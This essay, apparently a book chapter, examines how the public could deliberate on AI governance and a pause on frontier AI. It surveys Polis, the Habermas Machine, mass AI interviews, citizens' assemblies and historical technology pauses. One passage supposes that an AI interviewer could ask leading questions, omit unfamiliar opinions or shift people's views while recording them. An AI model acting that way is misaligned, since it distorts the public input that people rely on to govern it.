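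The best-known example is from Taiwan, where volunteers working with the government used Polis in 2015 to discuss whether to allow Uber. The participants split into supporters of Uber and supporters of the taxi trade, but both sides backed statements about insurance, safety and fair competition, and the government then wrote rules along those lines. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Kris Rose, a former Meta employee who now studies technology policy at Georgetown University, credits Taiwan's digital tools, together with changes in values and communication, with raising trust in government from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But Taiwan also elected a different government in that period and handled the start of the pandemic well, so Polis can't have caused much of the rise. Whether to license a taxi service is also a much easier question than whether to build superintelligence, since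 a city can allow Uber for a year and then reverse the decision.

In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, used Polis to ask roughly 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave. Participants in the project, called Collective Constitutional AI, cast more than 38,000 votes on over 1,100 statements. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into written principles and trained a model to follow them. Gardels reports in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* that in some areas this model gave less biased answers than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. So ordinary people can produce rules that engineers can use, but Anthropic did not ask them whether it should build a stronger model.

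The Collective Intelligence Project has also held Global Dialogues since 2024. In each round, about a thousand people from more than 60 countries answer survey questions, write answers in their own words, and vote on some of the other participants' answers. Software then estimates how many of the remaining participants would agree with each written answer. The organisers can repeat a question to see whether opinion is changing, and they reach people whom American and European pollsters miss. But a thousand people in 60 countries is an average of about 17 per country. If a pause could end only with a majority in every country, pollsters would need a much larger sample to tell whether that condition had been met.

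### Group statements written by AI

Polis can find statements that many people already like, but it can't combine two of them into a better one. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to do that, the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher of public debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in the 2024 *Science* paper *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

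British participants worked in small groups on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the draft with the broadest predicted support. Members wrote criticisms, the model revised its statement, and the group voted on the results.

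More than 5,700 people took part across the experiments. In one comparison, a participant acting as mediator wrote a statement from the same opinions as the AI, and group members preferred the AI's version 56% of the time. Agreement within groups was about eight percentage points higher after the process, the equivalent of four people in every 100 changing sides on an evenly split question. A trial with about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population also brought opinions closer together.

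These are modest gains. The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, and 56% is not far above an even split. The members never spoke to one another, and the system did not check whether what they wrote was true. The lack of fact-checking is serious in a debate on AI, because a group could agree on a statement that rests on a mistake about what AI can do. Even so, the system could give each of 10,000 groups a draft within minutes, and an organiser could not find that many good human mediators.

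### Interviewing hundreds of millions of people

In 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed consultation on a much larger scale, in an essay that Gardels quotes at length. OpenAI said that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June, and Google's and Meta's assistants have similar numbers. Landemore wants the companies to have their best models ask these users what they want AI to do for them, what it should never do, and who should govern it.

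The interviews would produce a draft statement within months, with separate results for each region so that a world average would not hide disagreements. People from many countries would then discuss the draft online, with AI moderators. Later, citizens' assemblies, and referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the draft. If AI develops too fast for these slower steps, the world would at least have the draft.

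It is already technically feasible to consult large numbers of people using AI. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week, on subjects including how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Unlike a printed survey, an AI interviewer can ask a follow-up question when an answer is unclear. Critics of the proposal are more concerned with who would take part, who would ask the questions, and whether anyone would have to take the answers into account.

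**People who don't use AI would be missing from the interviews.** They are more worried than users. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of Americans who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Leaving out non-users would lower the overall share expecting harm from 39% to about 35%, which is a small error. But heavy users would probably be the most likely to accept an interview, which would move the figure closer to 29%. Interviewing more people would not help, because they would be users too. Organisers can give more weight to under-represented groups, or run a smaller random survey alongside the interviews to measure the error. They could do the same for Polis, where anyone with a strong opinion can usually join.

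**The companies would be consulting people about themselves.** A company could ask which features people want and never ask whether it should train the next model, so the public would have good reason for suspicion. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Landemore answers that no government has ever been in contact with so many people at once, and that an independent record in the later stages would hold the companies to account. Rose, who helped run public forums at Meta, wants consultation to lead to a public council that oversees companies. It would be safer still for an outside body to choose the questions and keep the original answers. California already runs Engaged California, an AI-assisted discussion of AI and work, through a state office, so a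 company doesn't have to be in charge.

**An AI interviewer may not share the public's values.** Landemore cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey. Such a model could ask leading questions or omit unfamiliar opinions from its summary, and a persuasive one could change people's opinions while recording them. Landemore expects human discussion in the second stage to correct the draft, but that may be too late for opinions the draft left out. The organisers should therefore have models from several companies, and some people, summarise the same interviews separately and compare the results.

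**Nobody has to act on the answers.** In 2023 OpenAI paid for ten trial projects to gather public views on AI. Landemore, who advised on the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could have supported. In January 2026, three years after its experiment with the public, Anthropic published new principles for Claude, written by a small internal team with help from the model and a few outside experts. Taiwan's consultation did better because the government was waiting for the result. A legislature using Landemore's interviews during a pause could promise in advance to vote on every proposal that won a stated share of support in each region. Both the companies and the people interviewed would then have to take the answers seriously.

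## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

In an online consultation, a great many people each spend a few minutes. In a citizens' assembly, about a hundred people spend several weekends, and in a deliberative poll, several hundred or more spend a day or two. Assemblies and deliberative polls both choose participants by lottery, a method called sortition, usually balancing age, sex, region and similar traits. By November 2021 the OECD had counted almost 600 assemblies on public decisions, according to DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes them.

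### How an assembly works

A government or parliament starts by writing a mandate, which sets the question, the budget, the deadline and what will happen to the answer. It has to decide how much to leave to the assembly's members. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had to find socially just ways to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, and its members could not change that target. Asking how to make the most of AI would rule out a pause in advance, and asking how to prevent superintelligence would rule out building it. A mandate is too narrow if the sponsor can already list the acceptable answers. It can also be too broad if it includes technical diagnosis, which *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) would leave to specialists.

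The organiser then draws the members by lot. Suppose the organiser posts 20,000 invitations to random addresses and 4% lead to a volunteer, giving 800 people for 100 places. If 60% of them have a degree, compared with 35% of all adults, a simple lottery would produce an assembly with about 60 graduates. The organiser therefore draws 35 members from the 480 graduates and 65 from the 320 other volunteers, so a graduate has a 7% chance of a place and a non-graduate has a 20% chance. The organiser sets similar quotas for the other traits and uses software to search for a group that meets all of them while keeping each volunteer's chance as equal as possible.

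Quotas can't correct for a trait that the organiser didn't ask volunteers about. Suppose 30% of adults are very worried about AI and they are twice as likely as other adults to volunteer. They would then make up 46% of the volunteers and probably about 46 members of a 100-member assembly, even if the assembly matched the country perfectly on age and education. The organiser can avoid this by asking about AI on the reply form and reserving 30 places for very worried people.

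A draw can also go wrong through carelessness. In 2018, after the Irish assembly had finished its work on abortion, it had to drop seven new members because a recruiter had found them through acquaintances instead of knocking on doors. Organisers can make such errors easier to catch by publishing how many people they invited, how many volunteered, and how the volunteers differed from the population.

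Choosing witnesses is especially difficult for an assembly on AI, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. An organiser can put both an AI company and a campaign for a pause on the oversight group, and require both to approve the briefing papers. Witnesses can declare any shares they own in AI companies, and assembly members can call witnesses of their own. It is a bad sign if one side leaves the oversight group, or if assembly members can't fairly explain the argument they reject.

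Members usually alternate between hearing witnesses together and talking at small tables with a facilitator. The organiser has to decide how much time to leave for discussion, since expert testimony can easily fill a weekend. If the same few people do most of the talking, or members start to drop out, the facilitators need to change something.

Software can do some of the facilitating. In 2024, Taiwan held an online assembly on fraudulent adverts that used AI-generated images of real people. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, says that each table of ten had an AI system that displayed a transcript, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. An idea went forward only if everyone at the table could accept it. Tang approves of the fact that the most drastic proposals never got beyond a single table.

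That rule would be a poor way to decide on a pause. Suppose 90% of people would accept a pause and nobody changes their mind. The chance that a table of ten contains no opponent is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the proposal would fail at nearly two thirds of tables. If 30% were opposed, it would survive at only about one table in 35. The rule is useful for finding measures that almost everyone can accept, but it favours the status quo on a question that divides people.

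The members then draft their recommendations, usually with help from staff. The French convention split its 150 members into five groups, on subjects such as housing and transport, and lawyers helped turn their ideas into draft legislation. This produced detailed proposals, but most of the members voting on each one had not been in the group that studied it. An assembly that stays together covers fewer subjects, but its members understand them better. A clause needs more work if members can't explain it when they are about to vote, or if it is so vague that nobody could disagree with it, such as "AI must be safe".

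The organiser has to decide whether the final vote is on single measures or on packages, and how large a majority to require. A random sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a vote of 55 to 45 doesn't show what the whole country would decide after the same discussion. DemocracyNext wants assemblies to look for common ground that a supermajority supports, which reduces this problem. The French members mostly voted on packages, nearly all of which passed by very large majorities. Near-unanimity on a long list may mean that members trusted the other groups, so a second vote on the most disputed items is worth the time.

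Finally, the government must reply to the recommendations. It can promise beforehand to answer each one in writing by a fixed date, with reasons for any refusal, or it can make no commitment until it sees whether it likes them. If it weakens a measure and then counts it as accepted, that is a sign that it is protecting itself.

### How a deliberative poll works

Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that ordinary polls indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals. The political scientist James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what people would think if they had a good opportunity to consider a subject.

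In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a random sample and then invite its members to deliberate. Because those who decline have already answered the survey, the organisers can check whether their views differed from the participants' views. If the difference is large, the participants are not a representative sample. The organisers of a citizens' assembly usually can't make this check.

Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. They discuss it in small groups, question a panel of competing experts, and answer the same survey again in private. The organisers have to get advocates on each side to accept the briefing as fair. They should also survey a control group, a similar sample of people who do not take part. If the control group's opinions change as much as the participants', the news probably caused the change.

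Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to agree, so there is less pressure to go along with the group. But they can only judge proposals that somebody else has written. Deliberative polls are therefore better for measuring whether an informed public would consent to superintelligence, and citizens' assemblies for working out the conditions for consent.

### What such bodies have concluded about AI

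Most assemblies and deliberative polls on AI have dealt with products that people already use or soon will.

| Body | Size | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Two citizens' juries, United Kingdom, 2019 | 36 | Whether AI systems should have to explain their decisions |
| People's Panel on AI, United Kingdom, 2023 | 11 | The debates around the government's AI Safety Summit |
| Meta's forums on generative AI, several countries, 2023 and 2024 | Over 1,000 each | How chatbots should treat their users |
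| Citizens' panel, Belgium, 2024 | 60 | The development of AI in Europe |
| Online assembly, Taiwan, 2024 | 447 | Fraudulent adverts made with AI |

The British juries, which are small assemblies, sat for five days each. Their members thought that a hospital should use the more accurate system to diagnose a stroke even if nobody could explain its decisions. They put more weight on an explanation in recruitment and criminal justice. The distinction is sensible because a patient mainly wants the right diagnosis, while a rejected applicant may want to challenge the decision. The data protection regulator drew on the results in its guidance.

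The People's Panel watched events held around the summit and recommended creating a global body for AI that would include citizens and helping workers whose jobs changed. The panel had eleven members, too few to represent a country, and no government had promised to reply to its recommendations.

According to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped Meta run its forums, which followed an earlier one on bullying in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. Most participants in the 2023 forum would let chatbots remember past conversations and behave like humans as long as users knew. Meta chose the subject and decided what to do with the answers. In 2025 the Stanford lab announced another forum on AI agents, with Meta and other companies.

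Connected by Data's *Options for a Global Citizens Assembly on AI* records that the Belgian panel met for three weekends while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the EU's council of ministers. It was the first such panel to accompany a presidency. But negotiators had agreed on the main content of the AI Act, Europe's most important law on AI, in December 2023, so the panel met too late to affect it.

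Taiwan's assembly had the clearest effect. According to Tang, the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what it should do about the fraud, then selected 447 people to match the population. Within the year, parliament passed a law that made large platforms verify their advertisers and could make the platforms liable for victims' losses. The members had a narrow question, most of them wanted to stop the fraud, and the government was ready to act.

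Canada has also held citizens' assemblies on related subjects. Its assemblies on democratic expression recommended a regulator for digital services and more openness about how algorithms make decisions, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

**None of these organisers asked members whether to pause frontier AI or whether anyone should build superintelligence.** The results show that ordinary people can make careful judgements about AI. But whether a chatbot should remember a conversation is a much easier question than whether to pause, partly because people have used chatbots and a company can change the setting later. Nobody knows how opinion on a pause would change after several days of evidence. The closest precedent is the board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that considered disputed and possibly dangerous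 genetic experiments in 1976.

### Plans for a global assembly

Hélène Landemore has argued for assemblies on AI since at least 2023, when *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) recommended them for governing the AI revolution. In 2024, three organisations, Connected by Data, Iswe and Kiito, published an options paper for global citizen deliberation on AI. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) lists the options paper's four recommendations. Reema Patel and Rich Wilson are both helping to build a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly.

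The three organisations wanted to attach the assembly to an institution that would respond to it, pay for large-scale deliberation, set up ways to learn from each round, and connect the work with social movements.

The permanent assembly launched in New York in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others, and began with climate change. Patel and Wilson expected it to start deliberating on AI in early 2026. In the same year, a campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI sent the United Nations recommendations for including citizens in its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. These groups have worked more on connecting with official institutions than on any particular question about AI.

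Landemore's plan, published in August 2026, would also end with a global assembly, after the AI interviews and the online discussions. She wants the United Nations to convene the assembly. She would have preferred people to meet in person from the start, but she doubts there is time.

She admits that the early drafts would have limited legitimacy because they would leave many people out. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions. This is a reasonable defence of a draft that people can revise, but a much weaker defence of a decision to build superintelligence, because those left out might never get the chance to correct it.

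The final document would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She adds that countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and chip supplies. That threat would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips. A norm that takes decades to gain strength would also come too late for a decision companies might make within a few years.

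A month later, Landemore and Tang (2026) made the most direct proposal on the speed of AI in their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the AI companies and national governments. They support outside evaluators but point out that the companies hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply. An assembly could be a witness that rival companies and states all find credible.

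People who propose an assembly together don't necessarily support a pause. In *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, Tang (2026) compares AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets, and argues that translation and other tools known to be safe should keep accelerating, while the computing power for systems that nobody understands should go to safe uses instead. In practice, this would mean halting some frontier training, and an assembly could help decide which systems are safe enough.

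If a global assembly of 100 people matched the world's population, about 18 members would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States, one of the countries it would most need to persuade. With so few Americans in the assembly, an American president could easily dismiss its request that American companies stop developing frontier AI. The organisers could give more seats to countries with leading AI companies, but people elsewhere share the risk and would have good reason to object.

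A global assembly on climate set a precedent for the draw in 2021. Its organisers picked 100 places on a map by lottery, with higher odds for densely populated areas, and local groups recruited a member near each one. The members met online and presented a declaration at that year's United Nations climate talks, but no government had to respond to it. Independence from governments makes such a body more credible but also easier for governments to ignore.

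### A citizens' council with purchasing power

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, wants to use government contracts to give citizens influence over AI constitutions, the documents in which companies set out the values and rules their models should follow. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing.

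The council would choose three constitutions from a pool of drafts. Companies and research organisations could submit drafts, and so could any member of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. To sell a model to the federal government, a company would have to train it on one of the three. Companies could refuse and give up federal contracts, but Frazier thinks few would. He also expects many private customers to prefer models that meet the same standard.

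This is easier to enforce than a declaration because the government can refuse to buy unapproved models. But the council would decide how models behave, not whether anyone should build stronger ones, so a company could sell an approved model to the government while training a superintelligence in the same data centre. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would help prepare the briefing, assess the drafts and recommend when to review them, so a president who controlled the centre could influence the council at several points.

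AI would also change a great deal during each council's term. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. Frazier allows for this by letting the centre recall the council when a constitution becomes inadequate. Because AI changes so quickly, a standing council would also be useful for a pause. Its members would already know the subject, so Congress could put an urgent question to them without first recruiting and briefing an assembly.

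### Whether deliberation improves people's views

Deliberation can change people's opinions even when they seem to have made up their minds. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend. Among Republicans, support fell from 79% to 40% for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to return legally. In the South Korean poll on two nuclear reactors, more than a third of participants were undecided at first. By the end, almost everyone had an opinion, and 59.5% supported finishing the reactors.

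Participants may change their minds without reaching a better judgment. They usually know more at the end, which organisers can test with factual questions, and they have heard from people with different experiences. But a one-sided briefing would also change their minds. The best way to check the organisers' influence would be to run several separate assemblies on the same question, each with its own organisers and witnesses. If the assemblies reached similar conclusions, the choice of organiser probably didn't matter much.

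*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes something similar for AI, with parallel juries on safety, the economy, rights and shared global resources, and another jury to resolve conflicts between them. But each jury would have a different subject, so the juries would not check one another. A designer could fix this by giving the most important question to three juries.

Even when an assembly's members change their minds for good reasons, the rest of the public may not. Suppose support for lifting a ban on superintelligence rises from 45% to 70% among the members but remains at 45% among everyone else. The government then has to choose between the views of an informed minority and an uninformed majority. The assembly's view is the better guide for someone who wants a pause to produce better decisions, but it isn't enough for someone who wants consent, because the other citizens haven't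 agreed to anything. They would need to follow the assembly's work and then vote, which would take up more of the pause.

### Small numbers and the organiser's influence

Carnegie Endowment (2026) says such bodies have historically been limited in how well they can represent the public because they sample only tens or hundreds of people, and it sees AI as a way to include far more. Supporters also point to larger bodies. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* reports that ten European panels had gathered about 2,000 randomly chosen people from across the EU.

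Adding members reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct for some people being more likely to volunteer. In the example above, worried people would make up 46% of the assembly whether it had 100 members or 10,000. Larger numbers help most when an organiser wants to compare regions or small groups. They also mean more people know somebody who took part, which may make the result easier to trust.

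Some projects use AI to simulate what citizens would say. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise this in the collection from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy because it replaces people's participation with a computer's representation of their views. A simulation might help an organiser test a briefing paper, but it can't give consent for anyone.

The organiser's influence is a more serious problem than the size of the sample, especially when the organiser has money at stake. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) records that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy. As with the AI interviews, a company could leave its next training run off the agenda. A government that wants the economic growth could likewise ask an assembly how to spread the benefits of AI without mentioning a halt.

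Defenders answer that every other way of consulting the public has the same weakness. Ministers word referendum questions, lobbyists influence legislators, and newspapers choose which experts to quote. An assembly at least has rules that outsiders can inspect, and its members have enough time to notice when something is missing. That defence works only if members can act on what they notice, so the mandate should let them add questions and call witnesses the organiser did not choose.

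### What France and Ireland did with the results

President Emmanuel Macron promised that the French climate convention's proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The members made 149 proposals, and he immediately rejected three. In 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre calculated that the government had adopted 10% of the proposals intact, weakened 37% and rejected 53%. The government reported a much higher adoption rate because it included proposals it had adopted in part. The members gave the government an average grade of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken their work into account.

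One proposal would have ended domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected very few routes. Much of the damage came from the gap between this result and what Macron had promised the members. Defenders of the convention can still fairly say that France might have had no such rule without it, and that a parliament has the right to amend what 150 unelected people propose.

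Ireland's assembly on abortion, which had 99 members and a chair, is the usual counterexample. In 2017, 64% of the members who voted recommended that abortion be available without restriction as to reason, which went further than many politicians had expected. In the referendum a year later, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban, and parliament then legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks. The members and the voters answered different questions, but the similar majorities suggest that the assembly was a good guide to public opinion.

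The assembly may not have caused the change, since opinion in Ireland had been moving for years and politicians were looking for a way to deal with the subject. Irish voters also don't always follow an assembly. In March 2024 they rejected constitutional amendments on family and care, by 68% and 74%. Both amendments grew out of a later assembly on gender equality, although the government had softened the wording on care. In British Columbia, Canada, 58% of voters supported an assembly's plan for a new electoral system in 2005, short of the 60% the government required.

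France and Ireland differed partly because the Irish constitution required a referendum, so the government couldn't quietly weaken the central recommendation. Irish voters also faced a single question they could understand, while the French government could choose among 149 proposals and satisfy some of the members' wishes without conceding much. Patel and Wilson's organisations similarly want an institution attached to a global assembly, because otherwise nobody has a duty to respond.

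A decision on superintelligence could follow the Irish model, with a single yes-or-no question. But its politics would be closer to the French case, because large companies would have a lot of money at stake and could lobby to weaken the result after the assembly ended. The United States has no national referendum to prevent this, so Congress would have to bind itself before the assembly met, for example by scheduling a vote on the members' exact text, with no amendments.

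## What happened when earlier technologies were paused for public debate

Nobody has yet paused frontier AI for public deliberation, so evidence on how people use such a pause has to come from other technologies. Since the 1970s, scientists, a city and several governments have held back genetic engineering, genetically modified (GM) crops and nuclear power stations while people considered what to do about them. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, eight residents reached a verdict that became law a month later. In the Netherlands, tens of thousands of people went to meetings about energy, but the government then did the opposite of what they wanted.

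### Recombinant DNA at Asilomar and in Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and splice it into another, and called the result recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked colleagues around the world to put off the riskiest experiments until scientists had met to discuss them. Laboratories generally complied, though no law required them to.

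In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. In less than four days they agreed that most of the work could restart, with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment, and that a few experiments should stay paused. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued similar guidelines in June 1976.

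This pause is hard to fault as a safety measure. It lasted seven months, laboratories respected it, and it led to rules. But the public took no part, and the organisers limited the agenda to laboratory accidents, leaving out military uses and the question of whether people should alter living things at all. Residents of Cambridge objected to being left out, and when their city took up the subject the next year, they picketed city hall with signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation" (Cambridge Day, 2026).

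Harvard was planning a laboratory for some of the more dangerous experiments. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5 to 4 in July 1976 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The moratorium covered only work that needed P3 or P4 containment, the two highest of the NIH's four levels, so other research continued. Time's *Doomsday* reports that Harvard and MIT agreed to stop the restricted work. The council later extended the moratorium by three months and then by another 30 days, for a total of seven months.

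The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members of a review board. In his letter to the council for the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained why he had rejected two other designs. If he mixed supporters, opponents and neutral people, the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral ones. If he appointed scientists, he would struggle to find any without a settled view, since the dispute had started among scientists. So he picked residents, including a nun, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. Their main question was whether the P3 research proposed for Cambridge might harm public health there. They could hire consultants and ask to see the universities' laboratory designs.

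The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The Crimson had reported in August that the members would have two months, but they took five. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. One added rule required researchers at the P3 level to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory.

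The best evidence that the board did its job well is that the scientists George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the members' work, as Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually*. The next month the council defeated a complete ban proposed by the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. It then enacted the board's recommendations unanimously, as Dalton describes in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, and set up a permanent committee to oversee all such experiments in the city. The council had split 5 to 4 on the moratorium but agreed on the rules, although Vellucci filed an affidavit to record that he still opposed the work.

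This case supports the deliberation argument better than any other, but the pause disrupted unusually little research. Harvard's new laboratory wouldn't be ready until May or June 1977, so the last extension made no difference there, and only MIT had idle laboratories. The narrow question also had a drawback. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that almost all of the debate concerned accidental release, and that people ignored deliberate misuse.

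The halt may also have influenced the debate. Bob Neer, who later helped the city write rules for private laboratories, told Cambridge Day that residents took the scientists' willingness to stop as an admission of guilt. Citizens who learn that developers have paused a technology have a reason to think it dangerous before they hear any witnesses. Organisers of an AI assembly would face the same problem, whoever ordered the pause.

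Laboratories elsewhere carried on under the NIH guidelines. Meselson did not think any of the 12 other NIH-funded sites had to use the weakened bacteria, so Cambridge's researchers faced stricter rules than their rivals. Councillor Barbara Ackerman supported the board's rules partly because she thought a ban would fail. If scientists couldn't do the work in their laboratories, she said, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

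Seven months of delay and strict local rules didn't drive the biotechnology industry away from Cambridge. The genetic engineering company Biogen opened there in 1983, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits from the city. An opinion article in the Observer (2026), which applies the case to AI, goes too far in crediting the rules with building the industry, because companies also had good reasons to settle beside Harvard and MIT.

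### GM crops in Britain

In 1998 the British government began large field trials to see how growing GM crops that tolerate weedkiller would affect wildlife. The industry agreed not to grow GM crops commercially until the trials were over. In 2001 an official advisory commission recommended a public debate, and the government held one, called "GM Nation?", in the summer of 2003.

The debate ran for six weeks, from 3 June to 18 July. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes how it worked. About 1,000 people went to six national meetings. Councils and other large organisations hosted about 40 more, and voluntary groups held over 600 local ones. In all, an estimated 20,000 people attended. The organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires, on paper and online.

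Since anybody could come to the meetings, the organisers also recruited 77 people who broadly matched the population. They met in small closed groups, spent two weeks looking into the subject and keeping diaries, and then met again. In their report, the organisers used these groups to argue that the people at the open meetings were not an unrepresentative minority of activists. According to The Open University, critics challenged this claim, and the organisers then played it down. Even a random sample of 77 people would have had a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the groups could not have settled the matter.

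Rowe and colleagues were the debate's official evaluators, although the debate had no money to pay them. They found that participants enjoyed the meetings and mostly thought them fair, but were not very representative and were more negative about GM food than the wider public. To check this, the evaluators commissioned a survey of 1,363 people straight after the debate, using the same attitude questions. Only 36% opposed GM food overall, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). Many others were undecided or had mixed feelings, so the survey didn't show majority support, but a minister who treated the debate's questionnaires as a vote would have overestimated the opposition.

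The debate was also poorly timed. Its report came out in September 2003, when the results of the field trials were still a month away, according to a news report reposted in GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* (2003). The public therefore debated without the main information the pause was supposed to produce.

The trials influenced the decision more than the debate did. In March 2004 the government refused GM beet and oilseed rape, which had been worse for wildlife than ordinary varieties, and accepted one kind of maize, which had been better. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks because of the conditions attached. Rowe and colleagues conclude that the debate had only a minor influence on policy, with no clear input from its results.

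The commercial pause lasted about five years, and the public debate took up six weeks of it. The evaluators thought the organisers had too little time and money, and that the steering board had been unclear about its aims. The board sent them its list of objectives only after the first preparatory workshop. A longer pause would not have solved these problems, because the organisers were short of time even though the pause lasted years.

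Meanwhile, farmers in the rest of the world, mostly in the United States, Argentina and Canada, more than doubled the area they planted with GM crops. British farmers fell less far behind their European neighbours, because the European Union approved no new GM crops for growing in those years.

### New Zealand's Royal Commission

In 2000 New Zealand's government appointed a formal inquiry, the Royal Commission on Genetic Modification, whose members were a retired chief justice, a doctor, a scientist and a bishop. At the same time, it agreed a voluntary moratorium with the main scientific and commercial organisations in the field. They would not apply to release GM organisms or, with some limited exemptions, to field-test them until the commission had reported. The government later extended the moratorium to 31 October 2001 to give itself time to study the report, according to the Ministry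 for the Environment. Research in contained laboratories continued.

The commission worked for 14 months and held 50 public meetings, workshops and hui (Māori gatherings), according to Scoop's *About the Royal Commission on Genetic Modification*. More than 10,000 members of the public sent written submissions. The same share of Americans today would be nearly 900,000 people. But sending a submission did not involve deliberating with other members of the public. People wrote to the four commissioners, who weighed the arguments.

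New Zealand's Royal Commission on Genetic Modification found that most people were comfortable with genetic modification (GM) in medicine, while many strongly opposed other uses. The commission rejected both a GM-free New Zealand and unrestricted use, and made 49 recommendations under the theme of "preserving opportunities".

The Ministry for the Environment (2001) told the public that the government had promised to respond within three months of the report. The report came out on 27 July 2001, and the government replied on 30 October, three days late. Scoop's *Summary of key Government decisions* (2001) records that the government accepted the overall strategy. The government replaced the voluntary moratorium with a two-year restriction on commercial release and answered the individual recommendations in a separate document.

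Few citizens' assemblies get such a prompt and complete reply. It did not satisfy opponents, who wanted the moratorium extended, though the two-year restriction partly met that demand. One group of opponents had called the report "contradictory, confused and impractical" in Scoop's *Commission Report Contradictory And Impractical* (2001). The government was slower to carry out the other recommendations. In Scoop's *Restore Moratorium*, campaigners cited a 2008 review by the think tank now called the McGuinness Institute and counted 20 of the 49 recommendations as fully implemented after seven years. The campaigners wanted the moratorium back, so a low figure helped their case, but the review's main author was not one of them.

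The legal restriction ended in October 2003 despite large protests, but New Zealand's farmers grew no GM crops commercially in the following two decades. Approval was difficult to get, and many exporters thought overseas customers preferred food without GM ingredients. This gives some support to Barnett's worry about an indefinite ban on AI, because a temporary halt continued in practice after it had legally ended. But it continued partly because few companies wanted to sell GM products, while AI companies clearly want to sell theirs.

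### The Dutch debate on nuclear power

In the mid-1970s the Dutch government planned three new nuclear power stations. A 3% levy on electricity bills to help pay for an experimental reactor at Kalkar in Germany turned many people against nuclear power, and the government postponed the plans. In 1978 it accepted a proposal from a church, the trade unions and the association of municipalities for a national debate on energy. There was no formal moratorium. The two existing stations kept running, and officials kept working on plans for new ones.

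*Technology, risk and democracy* (Hagendijk and Terpstra, 2004) gives a detailed history. The prime minister, Dries van Agt, gave opponents good reason for suspicion when he told a newspaper in 1980 that he was already convinced the country needed nuclear energy, and that the debate was meant "to drum this into the people". The government also announced in advance that it would not be bound by the result.

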